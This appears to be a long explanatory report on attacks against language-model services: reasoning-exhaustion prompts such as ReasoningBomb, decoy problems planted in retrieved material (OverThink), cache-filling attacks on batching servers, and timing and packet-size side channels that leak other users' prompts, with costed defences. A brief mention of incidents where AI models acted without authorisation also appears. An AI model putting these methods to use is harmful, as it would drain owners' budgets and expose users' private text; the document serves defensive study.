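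## Can attackers exhaust a model's compute or its owner's budget?

An attacker can cause an outage like this without breaking into anything. An exhaustion attack uses requests that cost the attacker little and the victim much, so its strength is a ratio:

**asymmetry = cost imposed on the victim ÷ cost to the attacker**

How much the victim loses relative to what the attacker spends depends mainly on who pays for the tokens. *ReasoningBomb* (Liu, Wang et al., 2026) describes prompts averaging 181 tokens that made ten models generate 18,759 tokens on average. At GPT-6 Astra's prices, a request of that size costs $0.94. An attacker who buys access through the API pays the full amount, and the provider loses money only if serving the request costs more than it charges. If the attacker types the prompt into a shop's free chatbot, the shop pays the $0.94 and the attacker pays almost nothing.

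Subscriptions lie between these extremes. Suppose a customer pays $20 a month and each million output tokens costs the provider $10. Sending 3,000 of these prompts in a month would cost the provider $563, or 28 times the fee. In Liu's tests, simple factual questions took 1,158 tokens on average, so 3,000 of those would cost $35.

### Attackers, thieves and loops

An attacker can try to slow a service by occupying its chips or memory so that other users have to wait. An attacker can also try to run up the owner's bill, but this requires the service to stay up, because the spending stops when it goes down. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of software security risks, calls running up the bill "denial of wallet" and gives a hypothetical example in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*.

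Someone who steals credentials usually wants the model's answers, and the bill is a side effect. The thief sends requests with another customer's API key, a secret code the provider uses to identify whom to charge. At Sourcegraph, a maker of code-search software, an employee published an administrator's access token by mistake. In August 2023, an outsider used it to raise the usage limits of other accounts, which let people use the language model behind Sourcegraph's product for free. OWASP's entry lists the incident as a manipulation of API limits and a denial-of-service attack.

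An agent can also waste tokens without any attacker. When Su and colleagues had models solve the Tower of Hanoi one move at a time, the models often got stuck in loops. Some Claude Code customers probably lost part of their allowances to repeated work in spring 2026, though the cause was a caching fault rather than a looping agent.

### From sponge examples to long reasoning

Research on these attacks is older than ChatGPT. *Sponge Examples* (2021) introduced inputs designed to make language and vision models use as much time and energy as possible. The most direct way to do this to a model that generates text is to make it produce long outputs.

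Several later attacks used strings of text that made a model unlikely to generate its end marker. One of them, Engorgio, needs access to a model's internals to find these strings, which look like gibberish. A string that works on one model may have no effect on another. When Liu's team sent Engorgio prompts to the ten models, one version produced an average of 282 tokens, fewer than a simple factual question did.

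Attackers have an easier method with reasoning models, which already generate thousands of tokens on hard problems. OverThink (2025) hides a demanding decoy problem in material that a model retrieves while handling someone else's request. The attacker doesn't have to send the model any requests, and the user or the application's owner pays for the extra reasoning.

ReasoningBomb trains a language model to write short, natural-sounding puzzles that keep other models reasoning. For this training, it uses a small trained program that predicts how long the target model's response will be from the target's internal state, which takes about 0.2 milliseconds. Running the target on each puzzle and measuring the output would get slower as the puzzles improved. In one test, response times rose from 23 seconds to 191 over seven prompts.

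| Input | Average tokens generated by the ten models |
|---|---|
| Simple factual questions | 1,158 |
| Harder everyday reasoning questions | 4,267 |
| Competition mathematics | 11,926 |
| Puzzles from the same model without this training | 12,201 |
| ReasoningBomb, prompts of up to 256 tokens | 18,759 |

The trained model's puzzles were 54% more effective than the untrained model's, so most of the effect comes from simply posing a hard puzzle, which takes no special skill. Mathematics problems that weren't written as attacks used almost two-thirds as many tokens as the attack.

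The results also varied widely between models. The attack produced about 2,700 tokens from Kimi-K2, which does not reason before it answers, and 30,900 from MiniMax-M2, a reasoning model. GPT-5 generated 6,783, Gemini 3 generated 21,646 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 24,701. OverThink's decoys produced more tokens from GPT-5 (11,301) but needed much longer inputs. All these models date from 2025, and newer ones may need fewer tokens for the same puzzles.

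The paper's abstract also reports 286.7 output tokens per input token, but that figure is for a version with shorter prompts, which used 60 input tokens to produce 17,096 output tokens. The version that produced 18,759 output tokens has a ratio of about 104. Neither ratio measures the financial asymmetry, which depends on who pays.

### A tenth of the requests, most of the compute

Liu and colleagues simulated a server to find out how such prompts would affect other users. The server had eight A100s, which are older Nvidia data-centre chips, and handled one request at a time in order of arrival. Most requests were simple factual questions, and up to 10% were ReasoningBomb prompts.

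| Output cap (tokens) | Attack's share of compute time | Honest requests per minute, no attack | Honest requests per minute, 10% malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 27.4% | 9.65 | 6.90 |
| 8,000 | 43.0% | 8.69 | 5.73 |
| 16,000 | 57.2% | 7.89 | 4.36 |
| 32,000 | 64.3% | 8.52 | 4.28 |

With the highest cap, the 10% of requests that were malicious took 64.3% of the compute time and halved the number of legitimate requests the server completed. When only 1% of requests were malicious, they took 20.7% of the time.

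The throughput figures are rough. On a server that handles one request at a time, throughput for honest users should fall by the share of time the attacker takes, which would be 64.3% instead of the reported 49.8%. The answers to honest users may have differed in length between runs, and the simulation used only ten attack prompts. The attack still clearly reduces throughput, because a request that runs sixteen times as long blocks such a server for sixteen times as long.

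### When other users hardly notice

Large services normally process many requests at once. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (Wang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) tested long-output attacks on vLLM, a widely used serving program that does this through continuous batching. The test used a model with 8 billion parameters on a single L40S chip with 48 GB of memory and a batch size of 16. Even when 50% to 75% of the requests were malicious, other users waited only 3% to 5.7% longer for their first token. Each later token took about 5 milliseconds (roughly 7%) longer.

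Short requests can start and finish while a long one runs, so an attacker delays new requests mainly while the server processes the malicious input, a stage called prefill. Wang and colleagues show that each malicious request can add a delay of at most its prefill time divided by the number of places in the batch. With a prefill of 100 milliseconds and 16 places, the limit is 6.25 milliseconds, no matter how many tokens the model then generates.

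This limit applies only if the server has free memory and some idle capacity. If the attacker's long requests fill all 16 places, no other request can enter until one of them ends.

### Filling the shared memory

The protection also fails when the memory for the key-value caches is full. By default, vLLM admits requests in order of arrival. If the request at the front of the queue needs more memory than is free, all the requests behind it wait too, even those small enough to fit.

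Running requests need more memory with every token. When memory runs out, the server evicts the request it admitted last, discards that request's cache and later processes its whole text again. An attacker who keeps the memory almost full can trigger the next eviction with only a little more text, and each eviction makes the server repeat a long prefill.

In Wang's tests, an attack of this kind raised the average wait for a first token from 0.15 seconds to 11 seconds on Qwen3-8B, and from 0.13 seconds to 98 seconds on Gemma3-12B. At the token prices the researchers assumed, the malicious requests cost $0.75 and $0.67, respectively. The attacker could estimate how full the memory was from the speed of the answers it received, but this required a predictor trained on a similar machine.

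Wang and colleagues' own comparison doesn't fully support their claim that the older attacks are largely ineffective. ExtendAttack, an earlier method that prolongs reasoning, raised the average wait on a small DeepSeek model from 0.08 seconds to 13.29 seconds without using any information about the server's memory. This was longer than the 5.31 seconds the new method caused with ordinary text prompts. Long outputs also fill the cache, so an attacker can fill the memory without targeting it. The small delays of 3% to 5.7% come from one attack on one model, probably on a server with memory to spare.

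### Which result applies to which service

| | Liu's simulation | Wang's first test | Wang's memory-filling test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | eight A100 chips | one L40S chip | one L40S chip |
| Handling of requests | one at a time | continuous batching | continuous batching with the cache memory full |
| Malicious traffic | 10% of requests | 50–75% of requests | timed to keep the memory full |
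| Effect on other users | half as many requests completed | first token 3–5.7% later | wait for the first token up to 742 times as long |

Liu's result applies to a service that handles one request at a time. A small company's own server may work this way, and so does a large server whose memory can hold only one very long input.

A large hosted service with spare memory is closer to Wang's first test. Other users may notice nothing, but the provider still pays for the tokens. Batching lowers the cost of each token.

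The same service may be closer to the conditions of the memory-filling test at its daily peak, when legitimate requests already take up most of the memory. Wang and colleagues used traffic patterns from a real service and found that the attack cost up to 40% less at busy times. The attack can delay the first token more on services with short requests than on those with long ones. On Qwen3-8B, this delay grew 76-fold with short instructions and 41-fold with long conversations, although later tokens slowed down more in the long conversations.

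Size protects a provider to some extent. When Wang's team ran the same attack on the model spread over four chips instead of two, the delays shrank considerably, and with eight chips the attack failed. A stronger attack might have succeeded, but it would also have cost more. Neither team tried to overload a live service. Liu and colleagues sent prompts to commercial models only to count the tokens the models generated.

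### Sixth place on OWASP's list

In August 2026, OWASP published a new edition of its list of the ten most important security risks for applications built on language models. "Unbounded consumption", its term for excessive and uncontrolled use of a model, rose from tenth place to sixth. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*, OWASP attributed the rise to the resources and costs needed to deal with the problem. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) adds that the entry now centres on cost asymmetry and includes stolen credentials and manipulated workflows among the causes.

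Earlier editions relied on practitioners' judgment. For the new one, OWASP also collected records of 7,714 incidents, 6,639 of them detailed enough to classify, according to ReversingLabs. The practitioners' vote counts for three-quarters of the ranking and the incident data for one-quarter. The project's leaders chose these weights so that one unusual year of data could not overturn the vote.

The ranking mostly reflects the opinion of people who work on these risks that exhaustion has become more urgent relative to the other nine. It doesn't measure how often attacks happen or how much they cost. The method also changed between the two editions, so part of the rise may come from the new data rather than a new danger. Votes can differ greatly from incident data. Prompt injection, in which someone's text makes a model depart from its developer's intentions, ranked first, although the incident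 data alone would have left it out of the top ten.

Besides exhaustion, OWASP's 2025 entry includes attempts to copy a model by collecting large numbers of its answers. A provider may want to prevent this even if the customer pays for every token.

### Token limits and output caps

OWASP's 2025 entry recommends limiting the number of requests each user can send. Such a limit does little against prompts that cause long reasoning, because one ReasoningBomb prompt produces as many tokens as 16 simple questions. According to Invicti, the 2026 edition calls for controls that count tokens.

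Nobody knows the length of an answer in advance, so the program has to reserve the full output cap when a request arrives and release the unused part afterwards. If it counts tokens only at the end, an attacker can start a hundred long requests before the first one counts toward the limit.

Suppose a free chatbot running on GPT-6 Astra allows each account 100,000 tokens a day. An attacker with one account can send five requests of ReasoningBomb's average size, which together cost the owner $4.70. With 1,000 accounts, the attack costs the owner $4,700 a day. The token limit therefore protects the owner only if new accounts are hard to get, for example because each needs a different payment card. The limit also stops honest users from finishing long tasks. The agent session described earlier would reach it in five steps.

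An output cap limits the damage from each request. In Liu's simulation, lowering the cap from 32,000 tokens to 4,000 cut the attack's share of compute from 64.3% to 27.4%. A lower cap also helps against memory-filling attacks, which need long outputs. But competition mathematics problems took almost 12,000 tokens on average, so with a cap of 4,000, many honest users with hard problems would wait and get no answer. A cap of 25,000 tokens, the amount OpenAI suggests reserving at first, would let the average attack run in full.

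No single cap can separate attacks from hard problems of the same length. A service can give unknown visitors a low cap and low reasoning effort, and raise both for known customers. This doesn't help much against a decoy problem planted in a web page, because the request comes from a known customer. An application can set a separate low cap for tasks that rarely need much reasoning, such as summarising a page.

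### Spending limits and stolen keys

A spending limit is the most reliable protection against an unlimited bill, but the service stops when the budget runs out. At $0.94 per request, about 1,060 requests would use up a monthly budget of $1,000. If the owner splits the budget into daily limits of $33, each outage ends the next day, but an attacker needs only 35 requests to cause one. Separate limits for anonymous visitors and paying customers are better, because anonymous visitors can then use up only their own share.

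Limits on each user of an application don't stop someone with a stolen key, because the thief sends requests directly to the provider. These requests look like the customer's own, so the provider may have no reason to refuse them. A separate spending limit on each key keeps the loss small. A key for a nightly report that costs $3 could have a limit of $5 a day.

Short-lived keys also help, because a thief can use a stolen key only until it expires. Dave Hayes of the software company FusionAuth told ReversingLabs that a model's credentials should give access only to what it needs, expire quickly and be easy to revoke. The same advice suits the keys a company uses to pay for the model.

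### Sharing the machine

Under fair scheduling, a server divides its work equally among active customer accounts instead of serving requests strictly in order of arrival. An attacker with one of ten active accounts then gets a tenth of the capacity, however long the outputs are, but an attacker with 90 of 100 active accounts still gets 90%.

A server can also let small requests go ahead of a large one that is waiting for memory. Wang and colleagues expect both methods to remove most of the delay before the first token. Neither frees the memory that running requests already hold, so later tokens can still be slow.

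If short requests can always go first, they may keep taking up memory as soon as it becomes free, and an honest user's long document may never be processed. The server can limit how long a request can be passed over, but then an attacker's long request can block the queue again.

Admission control checks whether the server has room for a request before starting it. A quota on cache memory prevents one customer from filling the server alone. With a quota of 100 GB on the example server's 500 GB, each customer could run two requests of 131,072 tokens at once, or 37 of 8,192. Five cooperating accounts could still fill the memory, so the quota should apply to a whole company or payment method if possible. However, the quota would exclude a million-token input even when the server was idle.

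Smaller caches make this conflict much less severe. With a cache as compact as DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's, an attacker would need hundreds of inputs of a million tokens each to fill the same memory, and an honest user could send one without getting near the quota.

A provider could also estimate the length of an answer before accepting the request, perhaps with the predictor that Liu and colleagues built for their attack. On a model it had not been trained for, the predictor correctly identified which of two prompts would produce the longer output 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That may be accurate enough to put requests that will probably produce long answers in a separate queue, but a service that refused them would turn away many honest users.

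### Detecting malicious prompts

Filters can recognise attacks that use strange text. Liu and colleagues combined a filter for improbable wording with a second language model, GPT-4o, that judged whether a prompt was meant to cause excessive reasoning. Together they caught every Engorgio prompt but only 0.2% of ReasoningBomb prompts. Adding a check on the first 2,000 tokens of output raised the ReasoningBomb detection rate to 1.6%. The same output check flagged 1.1% of ordinary mathematics problems, so the detectors could hardly distinguish those problems from ReasoningBomb attacks.

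This is unlikely to be a fault of one detector, since a difficult puzzle is a legitimate request. The attacker's intention shows only in the pattern of requests, for example when an account sends nothing but long puzzles day and night. But a researcher who tests a model on a thousand mathematics problems produces a similar pattern. A service can therefore first slow the account down and contact its owner, which does less harm than blocking it if the suspicion is wrong.

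Liu and colleagues suggest that prompt caching could make repeated attack prompts cheaper to serve, and they trained their system to vary its puzzles partly for this reason. But prompt caching saves only the cost of prefill. For a 60-token prompt with a 17,000-token output, almost all the cost is in decode, so the provider would save very little. Storing complete answers to identical prompts would save more, but even small variations in the puzzles would prevent those answers from being reused.

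### Stopping an agent that loops

Each request from a looping agent can be ordinary. Eilon Cohen, head of security research at Pillar Security, told ReversingLabs that one user request can lead to dozens or hundreds of operations, including calls to other services and repeated attempts at a failed step. If the agent, its software library and a gateway each try a failing call three times, the retries multiply and one step causes 27 calls. Cohen recommends setting budgets for each user and session, limiting steps, tool calls and running time, and adding circuit breakers, which halt a process when its consumption looks abnormal.

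If the program stops the hundred-step session described earlier after 20 steps, the input costs $11.50 at Astra's prices instead of $440.80. The program has to count the steps itself, because compaction could remove a limit that exists only in the conversation. The limit should also cover any helper agents. Otherwise, an agent limited to 100 steps can start ten helpers with the same limit and use another thousand steps.

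A low step limit would stop many legitimate tasks. The *AgentCyberRange* tests, for example, allow 500 steps for moving through a network. A circuit breaker can check for lack of progress instead, such as the same tool call returning the same result five times in a row. An agent waiting for a long test to finish can legitimately repeat a call this way, so it needs a way to wait without calling the model every few seconds.

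When an agent reaches a limit, the program can save the agent's state and prompt the user to decide whether to continue. An honest user then loses a few minutes instead of the work, and an agent stuck in a loop spends no more money until someone answers. A long overnight task may be paused until morning, so the agent's owner has to decide in advance how much it may spend each night.

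## Can response timing and shared caches leak private text?

An attacker who measures how fast a service responds can sometimes learn what other people have sent it. Providers save money by skipping work that a request doesn't need, and whether they can skip it depends on the text. This can make the response time or network traffic depend on the text too, so an observer may be able to infer part of the text without reading it. Security researchers call such an indirect source of information a side channel.

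Prompt caching and speculative decoding, a way of generating several tokens at once, create side channels. Streaming also creates one, although it saves the user's time rather than computation. The service sends each piece of an answer as soon as it is ready, so the network traffic depends on the text.

### Fast answers from a shared cache

Cached text gets a faster answer, so a cache shared by all customers can reveal that somebody else recently sent the same text. The observer needs only an ordinary account and a copy of the text, or a very good guess at it. Someone with a leaked draft contract could find out that another customer is having it analysed, but not which one.

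Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, tested 17 providers in September and October 2024. They sent random texts of 5,000 tokens and compared response times for texts whose beginning was cached with those for new texts. Eight providers cached inputs, and seven of them shared a cache among all customers. At OpenAI and Microsoft's Azure, the sharing affected a model that turns text into numbers for search. OpenAI's and Anthropic's chat models shared caches only within a customer's organisation, as documented.

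A test's precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, and its recall is the share of real cases it detects. Average precision, which averages precision over all levels of recall, was around 0.8 for most of the providers that cached inputs, compared with about 0.5 for guessing.

Gu and colleagues could not recover text they didn't already have. To do so, they would have had to reliably detect a single additional cached token, and one mistake would have ruined the rest. Their tests also added text to the cache, which made repeated measurements hard to interpret. After they reported their findings, at least five providers made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organisations.

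### Gateways that merge their customers

A gateway is a service that gives its customers access to many providers' models, often through the gateway's own accounts. The provider then treats the gateway's thousands of customers as one, so they all share a cache reserved for a single customer.

*CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested one model each from OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025. Customers who used the providers directly had separate caches. Fahey found that accounts shared caches at all three providers when requests went through the gateway OpenRouter. Only 4.8% of the test requests to OpenAI's model read another account's cached text, compared with all of the requests to Groq's model for which Groq reported a count. Sharing stopped when OpenRouter customers supplied their own provider keys. OpenRouter acknowledged Fahey's report and asked for access to his code, but did not respond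 after he sent an invitation.

Groq's response times showed no clear difference, so the result relied on the number of cached input tokens, which Groq included in its responses. Providers report this number so that customers can check their discounts, and slowing down cached answers would not have hidden it.

Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *KeyPooling*, examined five open-source gateway programs. By default, none gave each customer a separate provider credential, and all five exposed cached text between customers who shared a credential. On OpenRouter, the researchers found sharing between accounts for 12 of 28 model listings, which carried about a third of the eligible traffic. On one live route, they also recovered eight consecutive positions of a text they had planted, which Gu's team had not managed. The planted text contained only 16 bits of information, an average of two bits per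 position, which is equivalent to a choice among four equally likely words.

A gateway can't always solve this by opening more accounts. OpenAI separates caches by organisation. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, and allows each organisation at most 100 workspaces. A gateway with 101 customers and one Anthropic organisation so has to put at least two customers in the same workspace. On Amazon's and Google's clouds, caches for Anthropic's models are separated only by organisation. A company that uses workspaces to keep its legal and sales teams' caches apart would lose that separation if it switched to one of these clouds during an outage.

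### The size and timing of encrypted answers

Encryption hides the text of an answer but not its length. The usual methods add a fixed number of bytes to each piece of data, so a longer word makes a longer packet. When a service streams one token at a time, anyone who can observe the connection can estimate the length of each token. An internet provider, a government or the operator of a café's wireless network can do this without an account with the service.

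In 2024, Roy Weiss and colleagues used a language model to guess answers from their token lengths. *When Speculation Spills Secrets* (Wei, Abdulrazzag and colleagues, 2024) reports that they could reconstruct about 27% of the answers. Cloudflare, which runs AI models for its customers, responded by adding text of random length to each streamed piece of an answer.

In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025), both at Microsoft, tried to identify only the topic of a conversation. They had a language model write 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each version 100 times to 28 models, and mixed these requests with 11,716 unrelated questions. They then trained classifiers to recognise the topic from the sizes and timing of the encrypted packets.

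The best classifier reached an average precision of at least 98.0% for 13 of the 28 models. (The paper's text lists 17 models above 98%, but four of these score between 97.1% and 97.8% in its results table.) Scores for Google's and Amazon's models ranged from 71% to 84%. For most models, packet sizes alone were enough for a high score.

McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to change anything or never replied. All the measurements predate these changes, so they don't describe the services as they are now.

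### Why most alarms can be false

A classifier with a high score can still be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose an internet provider monitors a million conversations, of which 100 are about a forbidden topic. Its classifier recognises 95% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the others:

- correct alarms: 0.95 × 100 = 95
- false alarms: 0.01 × 999,900 = 9,999

Fewer than 1% of the alarms are correct. In a test with 100 conversations on the topic and 100 on other subjects, the same classifier would produce 95 correct alarms and one false one, a precision of 99%. Precision is much lower here because the topic is far rarer than in the test.

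An observer can make the classifier stricter. If it flags only 20% of the conversations on the topic and one in 100,000 of the others, it produces 20 correct alarms and 10 false ones. The observer misses most of the conversations on the topic but can trust the alarms much more, which may be enough for a government that only needs to find a few people to arrest.

*Whisper Leak* projects what share of an observer's alarms would be correct if the target topic occurred once for every 10,000 other conversations. For OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, which had an average precision of 98.0%, only 10.5% of alarms would be correct if the observer wanted to catch half of the conversations on that topic. If the observer wanted to catch only 20% of them, the projected share is 100% for this model and 16 others.

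This 100% is much less certain than it looks, because it means only that the classifier raised no false alarm at that setting in the test. Each test probably contained about 2,340 background questions, since a single false alarm among that many would produce the 10.5% figure. Zero false alarms in 2,340 questions is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about one in 780, at 95% confidence. At that rate and 20% recall, fewer than 2% of the alarms would be correct.

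McDonald and Bar Or recommend reading these projections cautiously because they extrapolate from a small test. They also give reasons a real observer might do better. Their classifiers improved with more training data, and several suspicious conversations from the same person give an observer more evidence than one does.

### Speculative decoding

Speculative decoding typically makes generation two to five times as fast. A small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them together in one pass, keeping those before the first one it rejects. A predictable phrase can therefore appear several tokens at a time, while an unusual name may need a separate pass for each token. Some versions take their drafts from stored text instead of a small model.

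The number of tokens in each step affects packet size, so the observer needs the same view of the connection as before. Wei and colleagues tested whether the pattern reveals which of 50 known medical questions a user asked. At a low temperature, where answers vary little, they identified the question 77.6% to 100% of the time across four versions of speculative decoding, compared with 2% for random guessing. At a high temperature, accuracy ranged from 24% to 99.6%.

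The 77.6% result came from a server that the researchers set up more than 1,500 miles from the user's computer. Packet timing alone gave 14.4% accuracy on that server, and 6.4% when the researchers simulated heavy traffic. Packet sizes are a better signal because they don't change when the network is busy.

A real observer would rarely have a list of 50 questions that includes the right one. When the researchers reworded the questions, the highest accuracy was between 18.8% and 40%, depending on the method. In another test, they trained the classifier on questions about 50 common diseases, without the users' actual questions. It then named a disease with similar symptoms in 23% to 36% of cases, compared with 6% for guessing. These results are most relevant to chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering questions about symptoms.

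The versions that draft from stored text can also leak that text. A user who can see which tokens arrive together can tell which phrases are probably in the store. Wei and colleagues recovered about 200,000 different sequences in three hours from a store of chatbot conversations. If a provider fills such a store with its customers' conversations, one customer could extract text written by another. Using only public text for the drafts removes this risk.

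Wei's team tested research software and its own server, so the study doesn't show how many commercial services are vulnerable. Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr had earlier found timing differences from such speed-ups in commercial models, including GPT-4 and Claude. Hiding the length of each token, a defence against Weiss's attack, is not enough to stop Wei's attack because the number of tokens per packet still varies. Wei's team could still identify the question more than half the time after making all tokens the same length.

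### Hiding a cached answer

Sun and Xiao (2026) show in *Where the Savings Go* that, on most current servers, a provider can't stop a cache shared by all customers from leaking by delaying cached answers until they take as long as uncached ones. Customers lose the speed, but the server still skips the cached computation and gets to the next requests sooner. On Sun and Xiao's test server, a cached text of 1,024 tokens let each of 16 waiting requests finish 68 to 69 milliseconds earlier. An attacker can measure the time saved on these other requests, even if the provider hides it perfectly on the cached one.

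The researchers report the attacker's advantage, which is the probability of labeling a cached text as cached minus the probability of labeling an uncached text as cached. A perfect test scores 1 and guessing scores 0. With texts of at least 256 tokens, one attempt gave an advantage of at least 0.98 on a server running at up to half its capacity. Base rates limit this attack too. If one in 1,000 candidate texts is in the cache, the researchers can guarantee only that at least 14% of positive results are correct.

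Random delays have to be very long to help. *Governing the KV Cache* (2026) proposes a defence that includes random variations in response timing of around 20 milliseconds. In Sun and Xiao's tests, the attacker's advantage stayed above 0.98 under load despite this noise. Reducing it to 0.1 on an otherwise idle server required an average delay of 9 to 16 times the time saved by the cache, or 0.15 to 4.9 seconds per response.

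Another approach is to share only harmless text. *Mirage* (2026) describes one such system, SafeKV, which looks for private content and restricts its reuse. But even when a document is public, the fact that someone is reading it can be sensitive. Sun and Xiao had a simulated user ask questions that a program answered with passages from Wikipedia. They were told when the user asked, and their guess at which of four passages the program had retrieved first was right in 97% of cases on an idle server and 85% at half capacity. A law firm that retrieves a published judgment might similarly reveal which case it is preparing.

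The problem extends beyond these defences, because any benefit a customer notices from text that only other people have sent is evidence that they sent it. Sun and Xiao prove that a customer's gain from text written by *k* others is at most proportional to *k* times the leakage the provider allows. If the provider allows no leakage, customers gain nothing from each other's text, and only the provider can keep the savings.

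Their results come from their own servers, not a commercial service. The attack became less reliable near full capacity, mainly because the server had already deleted the cached text. When requests went to one of four servers regardless of what each had cached, a single attempt had an advantage of at most 0.11 for a 1,024-token text. Honest customers also got fewer cache hits under that arrangement.

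Separate caches work as a defence, provided that they follow the real boundaries between users. A gateway, for example, has to pass its customers' identities on to the provider, which can't see them otherwise. In a design by Sun and colleagues, customers share the cache for the public instructions at the start of a request and have separate caches for everything after that. This raised the modelled cost by 1.7% to 2.5%. An observer could still learn that somebody uses a coding agent with those public instructions, but not what that person asked it.

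### What each defence costs

Streaming needs different defences because the observer is on the network and doesn't use the cache. The table compares both sets of defences. The percentages for padding, grouping and decoys come from separate tests, so small differences between them mean little.

| Defence | Protection | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate caches | stops leaks between customers | lost savings on text they have in common; 1.7–2.5% more if public instructions stay shared | Sun and colleagues |
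| Cached answers delayed to normal speed | advantage still 0.96–0.99 | customers lose the faster answers | Sun and Xiao |
| Random delays | advantage reduced to 0.1 | 0.15–4.9 seconds per response on average | Sun and Xiao |
| Random padding of packets | average precision for the topic falls from 97.5% to 92.9% | more data to send | McDonald and Bar Or |
| Padding to a fixed size | identification of questions falls to the level of guessing | 230 times as much data per packet | Wei and colleagues |
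| Tokens sent in groups of five | average precision falls from 98.2% to 94.8% | text appears in bursts | McDonald and Bar Or |
| Decoy packets | average precision falls from 98.1% to 93.3% | two to three times the traffic | McDonald and Bar Or |

The reductions for padding, grouping and decoys look small partly because McDonald and Bar Or chose a model that was unusually hard to protect. For most of the other models they tested, grouping tokens in fives removed most of the risk. A small reduction can also matter a lot when the topic is rare, because a few more false alarms per thousand conversations can far outnumber the correct ones. McDonald and Bar Or think random padding probably makes the current attack impractical, but they expect attacks to improve.

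The amount of padding also matters. Wei and colleagues added up to 48 random bytes to each packet, which made the data five to nine times as large. This reduced the accuracy of identifying questions almost to chance for two versions of speculative decoding, but only from 100% to about 30% for the version that drafts from stored text.

Padding every packet to 1,024 bytes stopped the attack in all cases, but it increased the amount of data sent 230-fold. An answer of 300 tokens would grow from little more than a kilobyte to at most about 300 kilobytes, roughly the size of a photograph. That is manageable on most connections, though not on a slow satellite link. Padding doesn't hide the timing of the packets, which for a few models in *Whisper Leak* was almost as revealing as their size.

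A service can also send the whole answer at once. The observer then sees only the total length and the total time, and the provider needs no extra bandwidth or computation. But at 38 tokens a second, the speed of the busy example server, the user would wait about eight seconds for a 300-token answer instead of seeing it start almost immediately.

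## How should a deployment be planned within these limits?

An agent that runs unattended can send each answer in one piece, because nobody minds waiting eight seconds for it. Many agents that triage security alerts work this way. When a company's monitoring software reports something suspicious, such as a login from an unusual country, the agent reads the alert and related records and decides whether an analyst should investigate.

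Suppose such an agent handles 2,000 alerts a day, each with 60,000 tokens of input and 3,000 of output, including reasoning. At the prices OpenAI listed for GPT-6 Astra in October 2026, the input costs $0.60 and the output $0.15, so each alert costs $0.75 and the daily bill is $1,500. The largest request the model accepts has 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. At the higher rate for long inputs, it costs $28.04, about 37 times as much as one of these alerts. If every alert grew to that size, the daily bill would be $56,080.

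### What official guidance covers

*Careful Adoption of Agentic Artificial Intelligence (AI) Services* contains the most detailed official advice on agents. The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote it with five other agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. One of them, the American civilian cyber agency CISA (2026), announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken strictly, this would rule out the triage agent, because security logs contain user names and details of the company's network.

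The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has published a shorter summary that refers companies to ETSI EN 304 223, an international standard for securing AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Publishes Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Use*, the NCSC considers an agent unready for deployment if its owner can't understand, monitor or contain what it does. In August, after several incidents in which AI models did things nobody had authorised, the NCSC added interim advice on sandboxes, credentials and human oversight. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that formal guidance will eventually replace the interim advice.

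The US standards institute NIST plans to adapt its general catalogue of security controls to different kinds of AI. Its project page *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated on 20 October 2026, lists planned versions for language models, single agents and groups of agents. The only draft on the page is an outline for predictive AI.

The six agencies recommend limits on an agent's use of resources and warn about attacks that exhaust them. They give no advice on how long an input can safely be, or on truncated output, compaction or power shortages. OWASP recommends limits on input size, timeouts and caps on queued actions, but gives no figures. A company therefore has to work out its own numbers, and those below are right only for the example.

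### Measuring the workload

The first step is to count the tokens in several weeks of real alerts, using the tokenizer of the model that will process them. The count has to include everything the program sends, such as the agent's instructions, the tool descriptions and every tool result. The average is enough to estimate the bill, but caps and capacity depend on the longest inputs. The team therefore also needs the maximum and the 99th percentile (the length that 99% of alerts stay below). The sample should include a busy day, because an attack can increase the number of alerts and the amount of log text that comes with each one.

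In the example, the program gathers the evidence first and normally makes a single request. If an agent instead collected the same 60,000 tokens in six steps of 10,000 and resent its history each time, it would send 210,000 tokens, and the input would cost $2.10 without caching. When the first bill is several times higher than forecast, the team has usually counted the documents but not the requests that resend them.

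The system in *Building an internal agent* gives the agent a count of tokens used and remaining after every message. If the program also saves those counts with the alert number, the team gets its measurements from normal operation.

### Testing accuracy and rules at those lengths

Benchmark scores can narrow the choice of models, but the team has to test the remaining ones on its own alerts. The team runs each model on past alerts with known outcomes, at input lengths of perhaps 10,000, 60,000 and 100,000 tokens. It keeps the decisive log lines the same and changes only the amount of real log text around them. If the agent misses more attacks at 100,000 tokens than at 10,000, it needs shorter inputs.

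Real attacks are rare, so small error rates matter. If 10 of the 2,000 daily alerts are real attacks and the agent recognises 95% of them, it misses one every two days. If it also flags 5% of the harmless alerts, analysts get about 100 false alarms a day.

The test needs a few hundred attacks to be informative. An agent that recognises 19 of 20 attacks scores 95%, but its true rate could be from 75% to almost 100%. If it recognises 285 of 300, the score is the same, but the likely range is 92% to 97%. Few companies have 300 confirmed attacks on file, so most will have to stage some on a test network.

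The same runs can test whether the agent follows its rules. The best rules to test are specific to the company, such as a ban on closing alerts about the payroll server without an analyst's approval. Each rule has to be in the same part of the input as it will be in production, because its position affects whether the model follows it.

A perfect score at every length usually means the test alerts are too easy to reveal a decline.

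### Full input, retrieval or splitting

The team can give the model all the evidence at once, have a search program select the relevant parts (retrieval), or divide the evidence among several requests and combine the results. The costs in the table assume 4,000 tokens of instructions and 56,000 of evidence.

| Method | Tokens in / out per alert | Cost per alert | Suits | Sign of a wrong choice |
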